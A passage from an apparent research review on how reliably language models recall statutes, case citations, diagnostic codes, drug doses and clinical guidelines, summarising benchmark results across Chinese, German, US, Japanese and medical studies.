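Accuracy fell sharply when the answer also had to give the right paragraph. Averaged over the models, only about a third of the answers with the right article also had the right paragraph. This supports the hypothesis that exact details are harder to recall, because the text is the same and only the precision of the answer changes.

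However, some of the drop may be due to the answer format. When an article has no separate paragraphs, the expected answer is "None", so a model that writes "1" would presumably be marked wrong. Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

In a second task, the models received a provision's number and had to recite its text. Doubao again did best, with a ROUGE-L score of 55.5 out of 100. Xu and colleagues put its error rate at roughly one character in eleven, but that is hard to reconcile with a score showing that the recited and official texts shared only about half their content. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o1 were at or near the bottom. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models can paraphrase the gist of a provision, because GPT-4o scored 0.592 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.808 for Doubao. But two unrelated passages of legal prose can also score fairly high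 on such a measure, and they report no baseline.

DeepSeek-R1's mistakes in this task show how a recitation goes wrong:

- **Text from a neighbouring article.** When asked for Article 63 of the road traffic law, which forbids pedestrians to climb over barriers, the model recited all of Article 62, on crossing the road, and then Article 63.
- **Text blended from distant articles.** The model recited Article 172 of the 2012 criminal procedure law correctly, then added sentences adapted from Article 234 on seized property. Article 234 sends certain seized property to the state treasury. The model's version sends it to the court.
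- **Invention.** Article 48 of the exit and entry law lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. The model instead produced a rule for travellers stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure, which is in no version of the law.
- **The wrong paragraph.** Asked for the third paragraph of Article 25 of the administrative litigation law, the model gave the fourth.

A reader without the statute at hand would find the blended text especially hard to spot, because it begins with a correct quotation. Xu and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear which kind of error is most common.

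They also list refusals as errors, which seems too harsh. Three of their four examples concern laws adopted in December 2023 or later, near the end of the model's training data. When a law may barely appear in that data, declining to recite it is better than making up its text.

As in Germany, the models with better recall tended to analyse cases better, but the correlation was weaker. Across the ten models, the correlation between naming the right article and the quality of case analysis was 0.61. Doubao had the best recall of articles and wording but came seventh in case analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, although all four Chinese models had better recall. AI graders scored this task too, but their ratings correlated well with those of three legal experts on a sample of 20 cases.

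Extra training on legal material may lead a model to cite more sections without making it more reliable. *GRACE* (2026) tests two models with about four billion weights on Canadian law. Without access to the statute, the fine-tuned model CLeAR-4B cited 16.5% of the sections used in the reference answers, while the general model Qwen3-4B cited 9.8%. But 44.6% of the sections CLeAR-4B cited were in the reference answers, compared with 74.3% for Qwen3-4B. Both models are very small by current standards, and a section missing from a reference answer may still be relevant.

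### The version in force

A section number can refer to different rules at different times. For example, a legislature that inserts a new article near the start of a statute may renumber every article after it. DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong version when asked for the third paragraph of Article 43 of China's civil procedure law as it stood in June 2017. That paragraph makes judges who take bribes legally responsible, but the model recited a rule about asking a judge to step aside, which Xu and colleagues trace to a much older version of the law.

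Models may apply a rule that the legislature has since amended, or apply the current rule to events that an older one governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested for both errors with 312 questions on six German statutes, including the Federal Building Code. An AI model drafted the questions, and legal experts rejected more than half of the drafts.

The first group of 115 questions concerns amendments made after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. German law required a signed letter until January 2025, when an email became enough. Prior and colleagues chose two older models, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, because they could not have learned of such changes. An AI grader gave ChatGPT-5.1 full marks for applying the right version of the law on 13.91% of the questions and Claude on 5.22%.

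These low scores are almost inevitable, since no model can recall a law passed after its training. How often the models declined to answer is more informative. They were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In this condition they received no texts, so declining was always the correct response. Claude declined 22 of the 115 questions and ChatGPT-5.1 declined none.

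ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions, but its reasoning never earned full marks. Many questions have only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would do slightly better. The low score makes sense if the model was applying the old law, because Prior and colleagues wrote the questions so that the old rule gives the wrong answer.

In the second group of questions, the older version of the law is the correct one. In one example, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one is available. This was unlawful until an amendment in August 2017 allowed it. On 113 questions like this, ChatGPT-5.2 applied the right version 34.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 15.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 12.4%. The shares fell to 17.9%, 9.5% and 9.5% on questions that needed several provisions. One of these concerns an auditor's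 liability for a €1.2 million loss. The cap on liability was €1 million in 2020 and is now €1.5 million, so applying the current cap overstates the liability by €200,000.

These models may not have remembered the old rules, or they may have remembered them but failed to see that they applied. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these failures. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, but a court deciding a case in 2023 must generally still apply the old law to a guarantee given in 2016. The researchers gave nine models facts and claims sampled from 51,956 judgments dated 2022 to 2024, and asked them to identify the provisions that governed each case, in the right version.

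All nine models scored above 70% on cases governed by the new Civil Code and below 25% on cases governed by earlier law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored no more than about 3% on the earlier-law cases, however much reasoning it did. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed.

Yet when shown a provision, the same models correctly identified whether it came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute 88% to 100% of the time. They also answered more than 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly. A simple hint about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to 50%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be in applying knowledge rather than recalling it.

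These results mean that a wrong-version error does not by itself prove that the model has forgotten the right version. The evidence is limited, though, because recognising a provision from two options is much easier than recalling one. The recognition test had 50 questions and the transition-rules test had 16. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less with the hint than Gemini did, reaching only 10% to 13%.

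### The place

Recall also varies with whose law the question concerns. Curran and colleagues built their 100 everyday problems from posts on a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 for each of four areas of law, and removed anything that revealed where the writer lived, so that they could set the same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The table shows the share of the three models' answers that contained any hallucination, major or minor. Each combination of area and city has 75 answers:

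| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 54.7% | 61.3% | 78.7% | 64.9% |
| Crime and traffic | 41.3% | 54.7% | 68.0% | 54.7% |
| Family | 42.7% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 51.1% |
| Employment | 42.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| All areas | 45% | 55% | 61% | 54% |

Major hallucinations followed the same order, at 24% in Los Angeles, 37% in London and 46% in Sydney. Housing was the worst area in all three cities.

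The Sydney results suggest that models make fewer errors on the law of larger jurisdictions. Employment law there is largely federal, and the models did as well on it as on any area of law in Los Angeles. Housing law is state law, and New South Wales has about 8 million people, compared with 39 million in California. The models cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times, and 39.4% of those answers contained a hallucination. They cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and made at least a minor error every time.

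Curran and colleagues suspect that larger jurisdictions generate more web pages about their laws, and so more training text, but they couldn't inspect the training data. How a place organises its law could also matter. The answers for Los Angeles drew on only 37 laws, because California gathers most of its rules into a few large codes, while those for Sydney drew on 62. This can't be the whole explanation, since the London answers drew on 78 and had fewer errors than Sydney's.

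The three models cited the same law for about 40% of the problems but the same pinpoint reference for only 8%. Several provisions may apply to one problem, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of the models was wrong. But the drop from law to pinpoint reference resembles the drop from article to paragraph in China.

In the California deposit example, the model cited the right section but the wrong subdivision, (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). It correctly stated the 21-day limit and said that the landlord must send an itemised statement of any deductions within the same period. The tenant's lease had ended 45 days earlier, so the tenant can rely on that limit and tell the landlord that the deposit is overdue. But a lawyer who copies the citation into a court filing sends the judge to a paragraph about something else. It isn't clear why the model cited (g)(1). If the legislature once inserted a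 new subdivision above it, (g)(1) may have been correct in an earlier version of the statute, and the model would then have cited the wrong version. Curran and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

All three models are now two years old, but newer ones still have trouble with local figures. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own limits, which Feng expressed as a percentage of the federal poverty level. The 153 questions covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered every question twice, with little or no reasoning and no search tools.

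The models gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of their answers. Some wrong answers were other states' figures. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405%.

A match with another state is weak evidence of a wrong-place error, however, because many states share the same limits and every state's limits change over time. Claude said that the limit for parents in Oklahoma was 41%. That is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Claude may have had the right state and the wrong year. Counting every match with another state gives 37 repeated wrong-place errors for Claude and 47 for GPT. After Feng excluded each state's own figures back to 2018, 10 and 25 remained. A few of those may be the right state's figures from before 2018.

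The models did worst on limits for parents, where 21% of Claude's answers and 28% of GPT's were correct. Some states set these limits in dollars, so the equivalent percentage changes each year even if the state doesn't change the dollar amount. Claude repeatedly gave a figure from an earlier year for 12 of the 51 jurisdictions, and GPT did so for 13.

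## Recall of court decisions

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges make much of the law. A court's decision can become a precedent that later courts follow in similar cases, so lawyers cite decisions as well as statutes. The evidence suggests that language models recall decisions less reliably than statutes, though measured error rates range from about 1% to 88%, depending on the model and what the researchers asked.

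### The parts of a case citation

An American case citation, such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), begins with the names of the parties. "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, a set of books that prints US court decisions. The pinpoint reference, 767, is the specific page being cited. The parentheses give the court, here the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year. Lawyers add later events, such as a higher court's reversal, at the end.

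Any part of a case citation can be wrong while the others are right, because the parties' names give no clue to the volume or page. A small error matters less when a model cites a statute, because the sections next to the right one often contain related rules, while the next decision in a reporter may be about anything.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. Sometimes the case doesn't exist, like the "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" that one plaintiff cited. Sometimes the name and the number belong to different cases, as when a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A citation can also identify the right decision but give the wrong page or include a quotation that the decision doesn't contain.

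The fifth kind is misattribution. A lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, as requiring plaintiffs to prove the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision doesn't address that point.

People make some of these mistakes without AI. One appeal brief written before ChatGPT cited a real decision but gave its volume as 216 instead of 276.

### Questions about randomly chosen cases

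*Large Legal Fictions*, the source of the 58% rate, tested ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, all now long out of date. Matthew Dahl and three colleagues drew 5,000 decisions at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They spread the sample evenly over the years, so it contains many old decisions that few lawyers would cite.

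The researchers gave the models 14 tasks and could check the answers to nine of them against existing records. These nine included saying whether a case exists, which court decided it, who wrote the opinion, where it was published and whether it affirmed the ruling under appeal. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated on 58% of these questions and Llama 2 on 88%.

The other five tasks, such as stating the central holding (the rule the decision establishes), had no answer key. The researchers asked each question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but this method misses cases where a model gives the same false answer twice, so the measured hallucination rates are lower bounds.

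The table gives ChatGPT 4's hallucination rates on five of the tasks. The prompts included worked examples, except in the last row:

| | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| The citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| The author of the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| A decision that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| The central holding (lower bound) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

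Across all tasks and models, hallucinations were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Part of this pattern comes from the questions, which named the reporter that published each case. A decision in the *U.S. Reports* can only be from the Supreme Court, but for a district court decision, the model had to choose among 94 courts.

The row for citations shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because the model declined more often when asked about obscure cases and so avoided errors. According to the paper, abstentions were too rare to matter, but some of its results are hard to explain otherwise. When asked for a quotation from an appeals court decision, ChatGPT 3.5 had a hallucination rate of 0% with a plain question and 100% when the prompt contained worked examples. It almost certainly declined to answer the plain question and made up quotations when given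 examples.

The researchers ranked Supreme Court decisions by prominence, using a score that is high when other important decisions cite them. Hallucinations fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile, and Llama 2 didn't show that drop. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the court's oldest and newest ones. Among appeals courts, they did well on those that cover California and New York and worst on the one for the District of Columbia. Lawyers regard that court as highly influential, so a court's reputation is an imperfect guide to how accurately models recall its decisions.

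The models also often made errors about whether a decision was still good law. ChatGPT 4 gave the wrong year of overruling for 73% of 279 overruled Supreme Court decisions. When asked when the court had overruled a decision that still stood, it accepted the false premise 53% of the time.

A later check suggests that the contradiction method missed many errors. For their own dataset, Liu and colleagues compared 300 of the models' statements of holdings with Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The original method had marked 185 of them (62%) as hallucinations, but 258 (86%) were wrong, even though the team had favoured answers without a contradiction when choosing the sample.

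### Citations that the model chooses

People who use a chatbot to draft a court filing usually describe a dispute and let the model choose the authorities, rather than ask about a random case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University tested this use with eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version.

The team took real filings that contained AI-invented citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt sets out a plaintiff's finances and asks for a formal objection, citing relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay the court fees. The eight models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database.

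GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The team estimates that a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. That estimate may be somewhat too low, because some prompts resemble each other. For example, the two that the paper prints concern the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection, with different facts.

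Checking citations against Westlaw as well as CourtListener made a large difference. The team also extracted 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them (about 10%). A check against CourtListener alone could therefore have wrongly flagged more real cases than GPT-5.1 invented. Ovcharov found a similar problem with the small database of Ukrainian decisions.

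The published rates are lower bounds on the share of citations with any error. The team counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its number. They didn't count wrong pages, altered quotations or misattributions. The rates do include some less serious errors, since a real and relevant case with one wrong digit in its volume number would count as hallucinated.

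The description of the experiment doesn't mention web search. If the models couldn't use it, the rates measure what they recall without looking anything up, and a user whose chatbot looks up cases might see fewer fabrications. The prompts may also be harder than average, because each came from a filing in which an AI had already fabricated something.

Newer models also cited more cases per document. The average was about 11 citations, assuming each model wrote one document per prompt. If errors were independent, a document of that length would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and a 53% chance at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures, but a litigant who submits a GPT-5.1 draft unchecked still takes a considerable risk.

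The cases were also less famous. Other decisions had cited the median case in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. This difference doesn't seem to explain the recent rise in hallucinations, despite the earlier finding that models are most accurate on famous cases, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest hallucination rates.

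The Princeton data indicate that progress on invented citations stalled among free ChatGPT models between mid-2024 and late 2025, though GPT-5.1 still invented far fewer than GPT-3.5. This is a narrower conclusion than the one in *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), which cites the Princeton result as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the Princeton researchers' own summary, limits the finding to free or low-cost models. More capable paid models may do better.

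### Why 58% and 6.57% are not comparable

The 58% in *Large Legal Fictions* is the rate of wrong answers to questions about cases that the researchers picked, while the 6.57% in the Princeton experiment is the rate of false citations among cases that the model picked. Because the two rates measure different things, the fall from one to the other is not a measure of progress.

Suppose a model recalls 1,000 out of 100,000 decisions perfectly and guesses wrongly about the rest. It will be wrong 99% of the time when asked about a random decision, but it could draft a brief without inventing any decisions by citing only the 1,000 it recalls. Real models' error rates fall somewhere between these extremes, and a low rate of invented citations in briefs doesn't show that a model recalls much case law.

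The two studies also count different errors. The first counts naming the wrong judge as the author of an opinion as a hallucination, but the second doesn't check the author. The first study also supplied the names of real cases in most of its questions, so it provides little evidence of how often a model would invent a case unprompted.

### Precedents and statutes in the same answers

Neither study compares decisions with statutes, but a Japanese study from April 2026 does, using the same models and exam answers for both. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with sample answers plus the text of relevant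 statutes.

A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 answers. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number matched no real statute or precedent, or if the quoted content contradicted the source. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinated, compared with 381 of the 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%).

The comparison somewhat favours statutes, because for a third of the answers the model was given statutes but no precedents. This can't explain the gap, because even if every false mention of a statute came from the other two-thirds, the rate there would be at most 23%, based on the published counts.

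The model matters more. From the published counts, o3 produced 539 of the 676 hallucinations, or 80%, so the 66.9% may largely describe o3. It mentioned a statute or precedent about 29 times per answer, compared with six or seven times for GPT-4o. The table gives the hallucination rates for statutes and precedents together:

| | Question alone | With sample answers | With statutes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
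| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

An answer that cites little law has few chances to cite it wrongly, so GPT-4o's low rates don't mean that its answers were good. The law professors who marked the essays gave it 16 to 18 points out of 100, the lowest scores of the three models, while o3 averaged about 30.

The rate also varied by subject, from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. Choi and colleagues don't separate statutes from precedents in these figures, and differences in the mix of the two could account for much of the variation. If half of the mentions in a subject were precedents, its rate would reach about 41% even if the models recalled its statutes and precedents as accurately as those in other subjects.

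All three models are old, and only one person labelled the mentions. Still, the 52-point gap is far larger than most of the differences between principles and provisions in the planning tests. It also complicates the hypothesis that models recall specific rules worst, because these models got statutes right much more often than court decisions, even though a section number is as specific as the date of a judgment.

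### Newer models

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked for the errors that the Princeton count leaves out. They asked models legal questions, many in the style of bar exams, and followed each with two more in the same conversation. They told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model then looked up the sources to check whether they supported the claims.

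For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, 33.5% of claims failed without web search and 35.6% failed with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, 44.8% failed without search and 33.0% failed with it. In every field that required citations, real sources that didn't support the claim were far more common than invented or wrongly identified ones. This suggests that counting only nonexistent cases misses most of the errors in a legal answer.

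The claims behind the legal figures could rest on a statute or a textbook rule as well as a court decision, so the figures don't isolate court decisions. A claim that fails the check can still be correct law if the model cited a poor source for it. Fan and colleagues also found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A user who asks a follow-up question may see the same false citation again and take the repetition as confirmation.

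No published test appears to measure how often models released in the second half of 2026 invent court decisions. The nearest recent evidence concerns statutes. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) had 33 models cite Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections existed. The best models almost never invented a section, while GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model, invented 14.9% of those it cited. Across all the models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and most of those came from two small Nemotron models.

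Models that are nearly perfect on whether statute sections exist may do worse on court decisions. A country has far more judgments than statutes, and in the Japanese answers, the models usually cited real statutes but got most of their precedents wrong.

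## Recall of doses, diagnostic codes and guidelines in medicine

Diagnostic codes are medicine's counterpart to section numbers in law. American hospitals record diagnoses using the more than 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. E11.9, for example, stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Doses, treatment thresholds and the recommendations in the current edition of a guideline are like legal provisions, because a small change makes them wrong. The way a disease develops and its usual symptoms are closer to legal principles. For example, textbooks, websites and patient leaflets all explain in their own words that type 2 diabetes damages blood vessels.

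A model that doesn't remember a dose can sometimes estimate it from similar drugs or the patient's weight. Diagnostic codes are harder to estimate, since nothing about type 2 diabetes suggests its ICD-10 code, E11. Codes therefore test exact recall better than doses do.

### Diagnostic and billing codes

The best-known test is now history, because all its models are obsolete. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected the distinct codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. They had 15,950 codes from ICD-10-CM, 7,697 from its predecessor ICD-9-CM and 3,673 from CPT, the American list of medical procedures. They gave each model the official description of a code and asked for the code, without any search tool. The table shows how often the latest version of each model gave exactly the right one:

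| | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4, 200 codes weighted by use | 78.5% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

For the last row, Soroush and colleagues drew 200 codes from each list, with frequently used codes more likely to be selected. The median ICD-10-CM code in that sample appeared about 1,700 times in a year of hospital records, compared with nine times for the median code in the full set. GPT-4's accuracy more than doubled. They think common codes also appear more often in the training data, though they couldn't inspect it. The weighted sample is closer to what a hospital codes each day, since common codes make up most of a hospital's entries.

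GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes were usually close to the right ones. More than 86% had at least three consecutive correct characters, and the errors mostly came after the third character. The first three characters give the category (E11 is type 2 diabetes) and the rest give the exact form. If the correct characters always started at the beginning of the code, GPT-4 found the right category about 91% of the time and the right code 34% of the time. Like the drop from article to paragraph in the Chinese statutes, this supports the hypothesis. However, there are far fewer categories than codes, so the category is also easier to get right.

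About 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers, or 12% of all its ICD-10-CM answers, were codes that don't exist. The rest of the wrong answers were real codes with other meanings. Two physicians reviewed the wrong answers in the weighted sample and judged 11% of the ICD-10-CM answers equivalent to the right code and another 13% correct but too general. Some errors had no visible logic. For example, the most common wrong procedure code for nearly every model was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins.

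GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse on a longer list of codes. Hou, Liu and colleagues found in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025) that it gave the exact ICD-10-CM code for 3.35% of descriptions. Their list covered all 74,260 codes, including tens of thousands that Mount Sinai had not used in a year.

Hou and colleagues then trained the model on every pair of code and description, and its accuracy rose to 97.48%. Llama-3.2-1B, which has only about one billion weights, went from almost zero to about 98.8%. The models were tested on the same pairs they were trained on, so these scores measure memorization and show that even a very small model can store nearly the whole list. In the planning test, by contrast, extra training on textbooks and old exams barely improved recall of regulations.

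The models' recall of the memorised codes depended heavily on how the descriptions were worded. Reordering the words lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy to 61% and Llama-3.2-1B's to 36%. Further training on varied wordings raised both to at least 85%.

#### Codes from models of 2026

In the most informative recent test, *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models hospital discharge summaries and asked for all the diagnostic codes. This is harder than recalling codes alone because a model must first decide which conditions count, so the scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's. Three models did the task twice, once from memory and once with tools for searching the official code books. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's codes that were right with the share of the right codes that it found. A perfect score is 1.

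| | Rare codes, memory | Rare codes, tools | Common codes, memory | Common codes, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The tools roughly doubled the scores on rare codes and made little difference on common ones, as expected if the models had memorised mainly the common codes. But about two-thirds of the gap between common and rare codes remained when the models could look everything up, so rare codes must also be harder to choose for reasons unrelated to memory. A code counted as rare if it appeared at most 100 times in a set of hospital records, which may not match how often it appears in the models' training data.

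The models did especially poorly on injuries, for which the coding rules require extra codes that record how and where the injury happened. Without tools, the three models supplied only 2% to 3% of the common codes in this group. The patient's notes often don't indicate that a place code is needed, so the models may have failed to recall the rule requiring it rather than the code itself.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) comes closer to isolating recall. Its system could question a simulated doctor who knew the official descriptions of the right codes but could not reveal the codes themselves. Even with unlimited questions, it scored only 44 out of 100 on F1 in the broadest test. The paper attributes this to codes that were close but wrong, such as M54.50 where the answer key had M54.5. But US authorities split M54.5, low back pain, into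 three codes in October 2021, and M54.50 is now the code for low back pain of unspecified type, so the answer key may be using the wrong version.

Most coding errors aren't near misses either. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.0 when only exact codes counted and 53.8 when matches up to two levels higher in the hierarchy also counted. The looser standard recovered about 11 of the 57 missing points. Models do much better when they only have to choose from a list of codes. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave models 10 to 100 candidates from a classification for primary care, and many of the models had F1 scores above 0.8.

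### Doses and prescriptions

Few studies test recall of doses alone. In most, the model must write a prescription for a described patient or identify what is wrong with a given prescription, so a wrong answer may come from poor recall of the drug or from misreading the case.

Results were poor in an early study, *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 wrote drug plans for eight intensive-care patients. Seven critical-care clinicians reviewed the plans and found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per plan, depending on the model. Between 16.3% and 57.1% of the plans contained a life-threatening recommendation.

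Results for newer models vary widely. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, from December 2025, tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini on 60 prescriptions for children, in two languages. The models had to spot errors in the dose or the choice of drug, and their accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Gemini to 93.3% for Copilot. GPT-4o scored 76.7% in English, although an earlier study had reported 100% for it on children's doses.

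All four models were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions (38%). This is less alarming than it sounds, although the paper treats it as a warning. Eight independent answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, would all be right on only 17% of prescriptions. The actual share was higher, which suggests the models tended to fail on the same difficult cases.

The best models' remaining errors may have little to do with remembering doses. *RxEval* (2026) tested 16 models on prescribing and gives selected examples, rather than counts, of recurring failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some cases, the model overlooked a documented allergy or a drug the patient was already taking. In others, it failed to infer impaired kidney function from laboratory values, and so didn't adjust the prescription.

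*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a case series published in October, also reports inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a standard dose can build up to a harmful level when they work poorly. A case series can show that these errors happen but not how often.

As in law, performance may depend on whose practice the questions reflect. *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, also from October 2026, used questions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. Kimi found the most errors, followed by DeepSeek, and the Chinese models as a group did better than ChatGPT. All five models did well on rule-based errors, such as the wrong dosage form or route of administration, but missed many problems in prescriptions for children and cancer patients. This is some evidence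 against the hypothesis, because the models handled simple rules better than complex judgements, although a model can often reject an unsuitable route without remembering an exact figure.

In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 common types of prescription error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 led in accuracy and robustness. After extra training, a mid-range model matched the leaders on short-answer questions, so missing knowledge probably explained some of its earlier weakness.

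### Guidelines, figures and references

Guidelines change from one edition to the next, and old editions stay in the training data. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models and found a failure rate of 69.2% for outdated guidelines or treatment recommendations, second only to incorrect treatment advice at 76.3%. GPT-5 did consistently better than most. Each rate covers only cases that test for that type of error, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers rely on an old guideline.

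Exact figures can also go wrong when the guideline hasn't changed, as the heart-rate threshold did in the cardiology review. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), two orthodontists put 100 questions about their field to five models without web access. A program flagged 53 of the 500 answers because they contained several numbers and few or no confirmed references. Both orthodontists rated each flagged answer, judging nine to contain a wrong value and 36 to be acceptable but unsourced. They couldn't settle the other eight. The program would have missed a wrong number in a well-referenced answer, so nine is a minimum.

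Invented references were much more common than wrong figures. Allaf and Ozcan looked up the models' references in PubMed and CrossRef, two large databases of research papers. Many lookups failed for technical reasons, and the last column leaves those out:

| | Not found | Lookup failed | Not found, of completed lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 23.8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% | 33.1% | 35% |
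| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 43.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.6% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 28.9% | 69% |

Some references that the program couldn't find may be real, because these databases don't reliably cover books and clinical guidelines. But in the answers where it could confirm no reference at all, the models gave 143 digital identifiers, and none existed. The rates may be higher than in ordinary use, since nearly half of the questions contained something fictitious, such as a made-up paper.

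Llama gave 10.8 references per answer and Claude gave 3.0. Of all answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment. Their criterion classed every false reference as harmless, though a doctor who wants to check a dose might disagree.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is the most prominent test of health answers, but its main score combines factual accuracy with other qualities, so an answer can gain points for clear communication even if it contains a wrong dose. According to TechRound, the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against these criteria.

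OpenAI has also published separate error rates for several models, including the GPT-5 models of 2025. The first two columns concern the Hard subset, made up of difficult conversations. The third covers a different subset, whose criteria at least two physicians had validated, and counts failures to adjust to "global health context":

| | Overall score, Hard | Hallucination rate, Hard | Failures on global context |
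|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 46.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 31.6% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 25.5% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 15.8% | 13.7% |

The overall scores, which OpenAI charts separately, don't track the error rates closely. The model o3 scored higher than GPT-5 without reasoning, but its hallucination rate was more than three times as high. OpenAI labels the figures error rates without giving the unit, so 1.6% could be a share of answers or of claims. The improvement from GPT-4o is large in either case.

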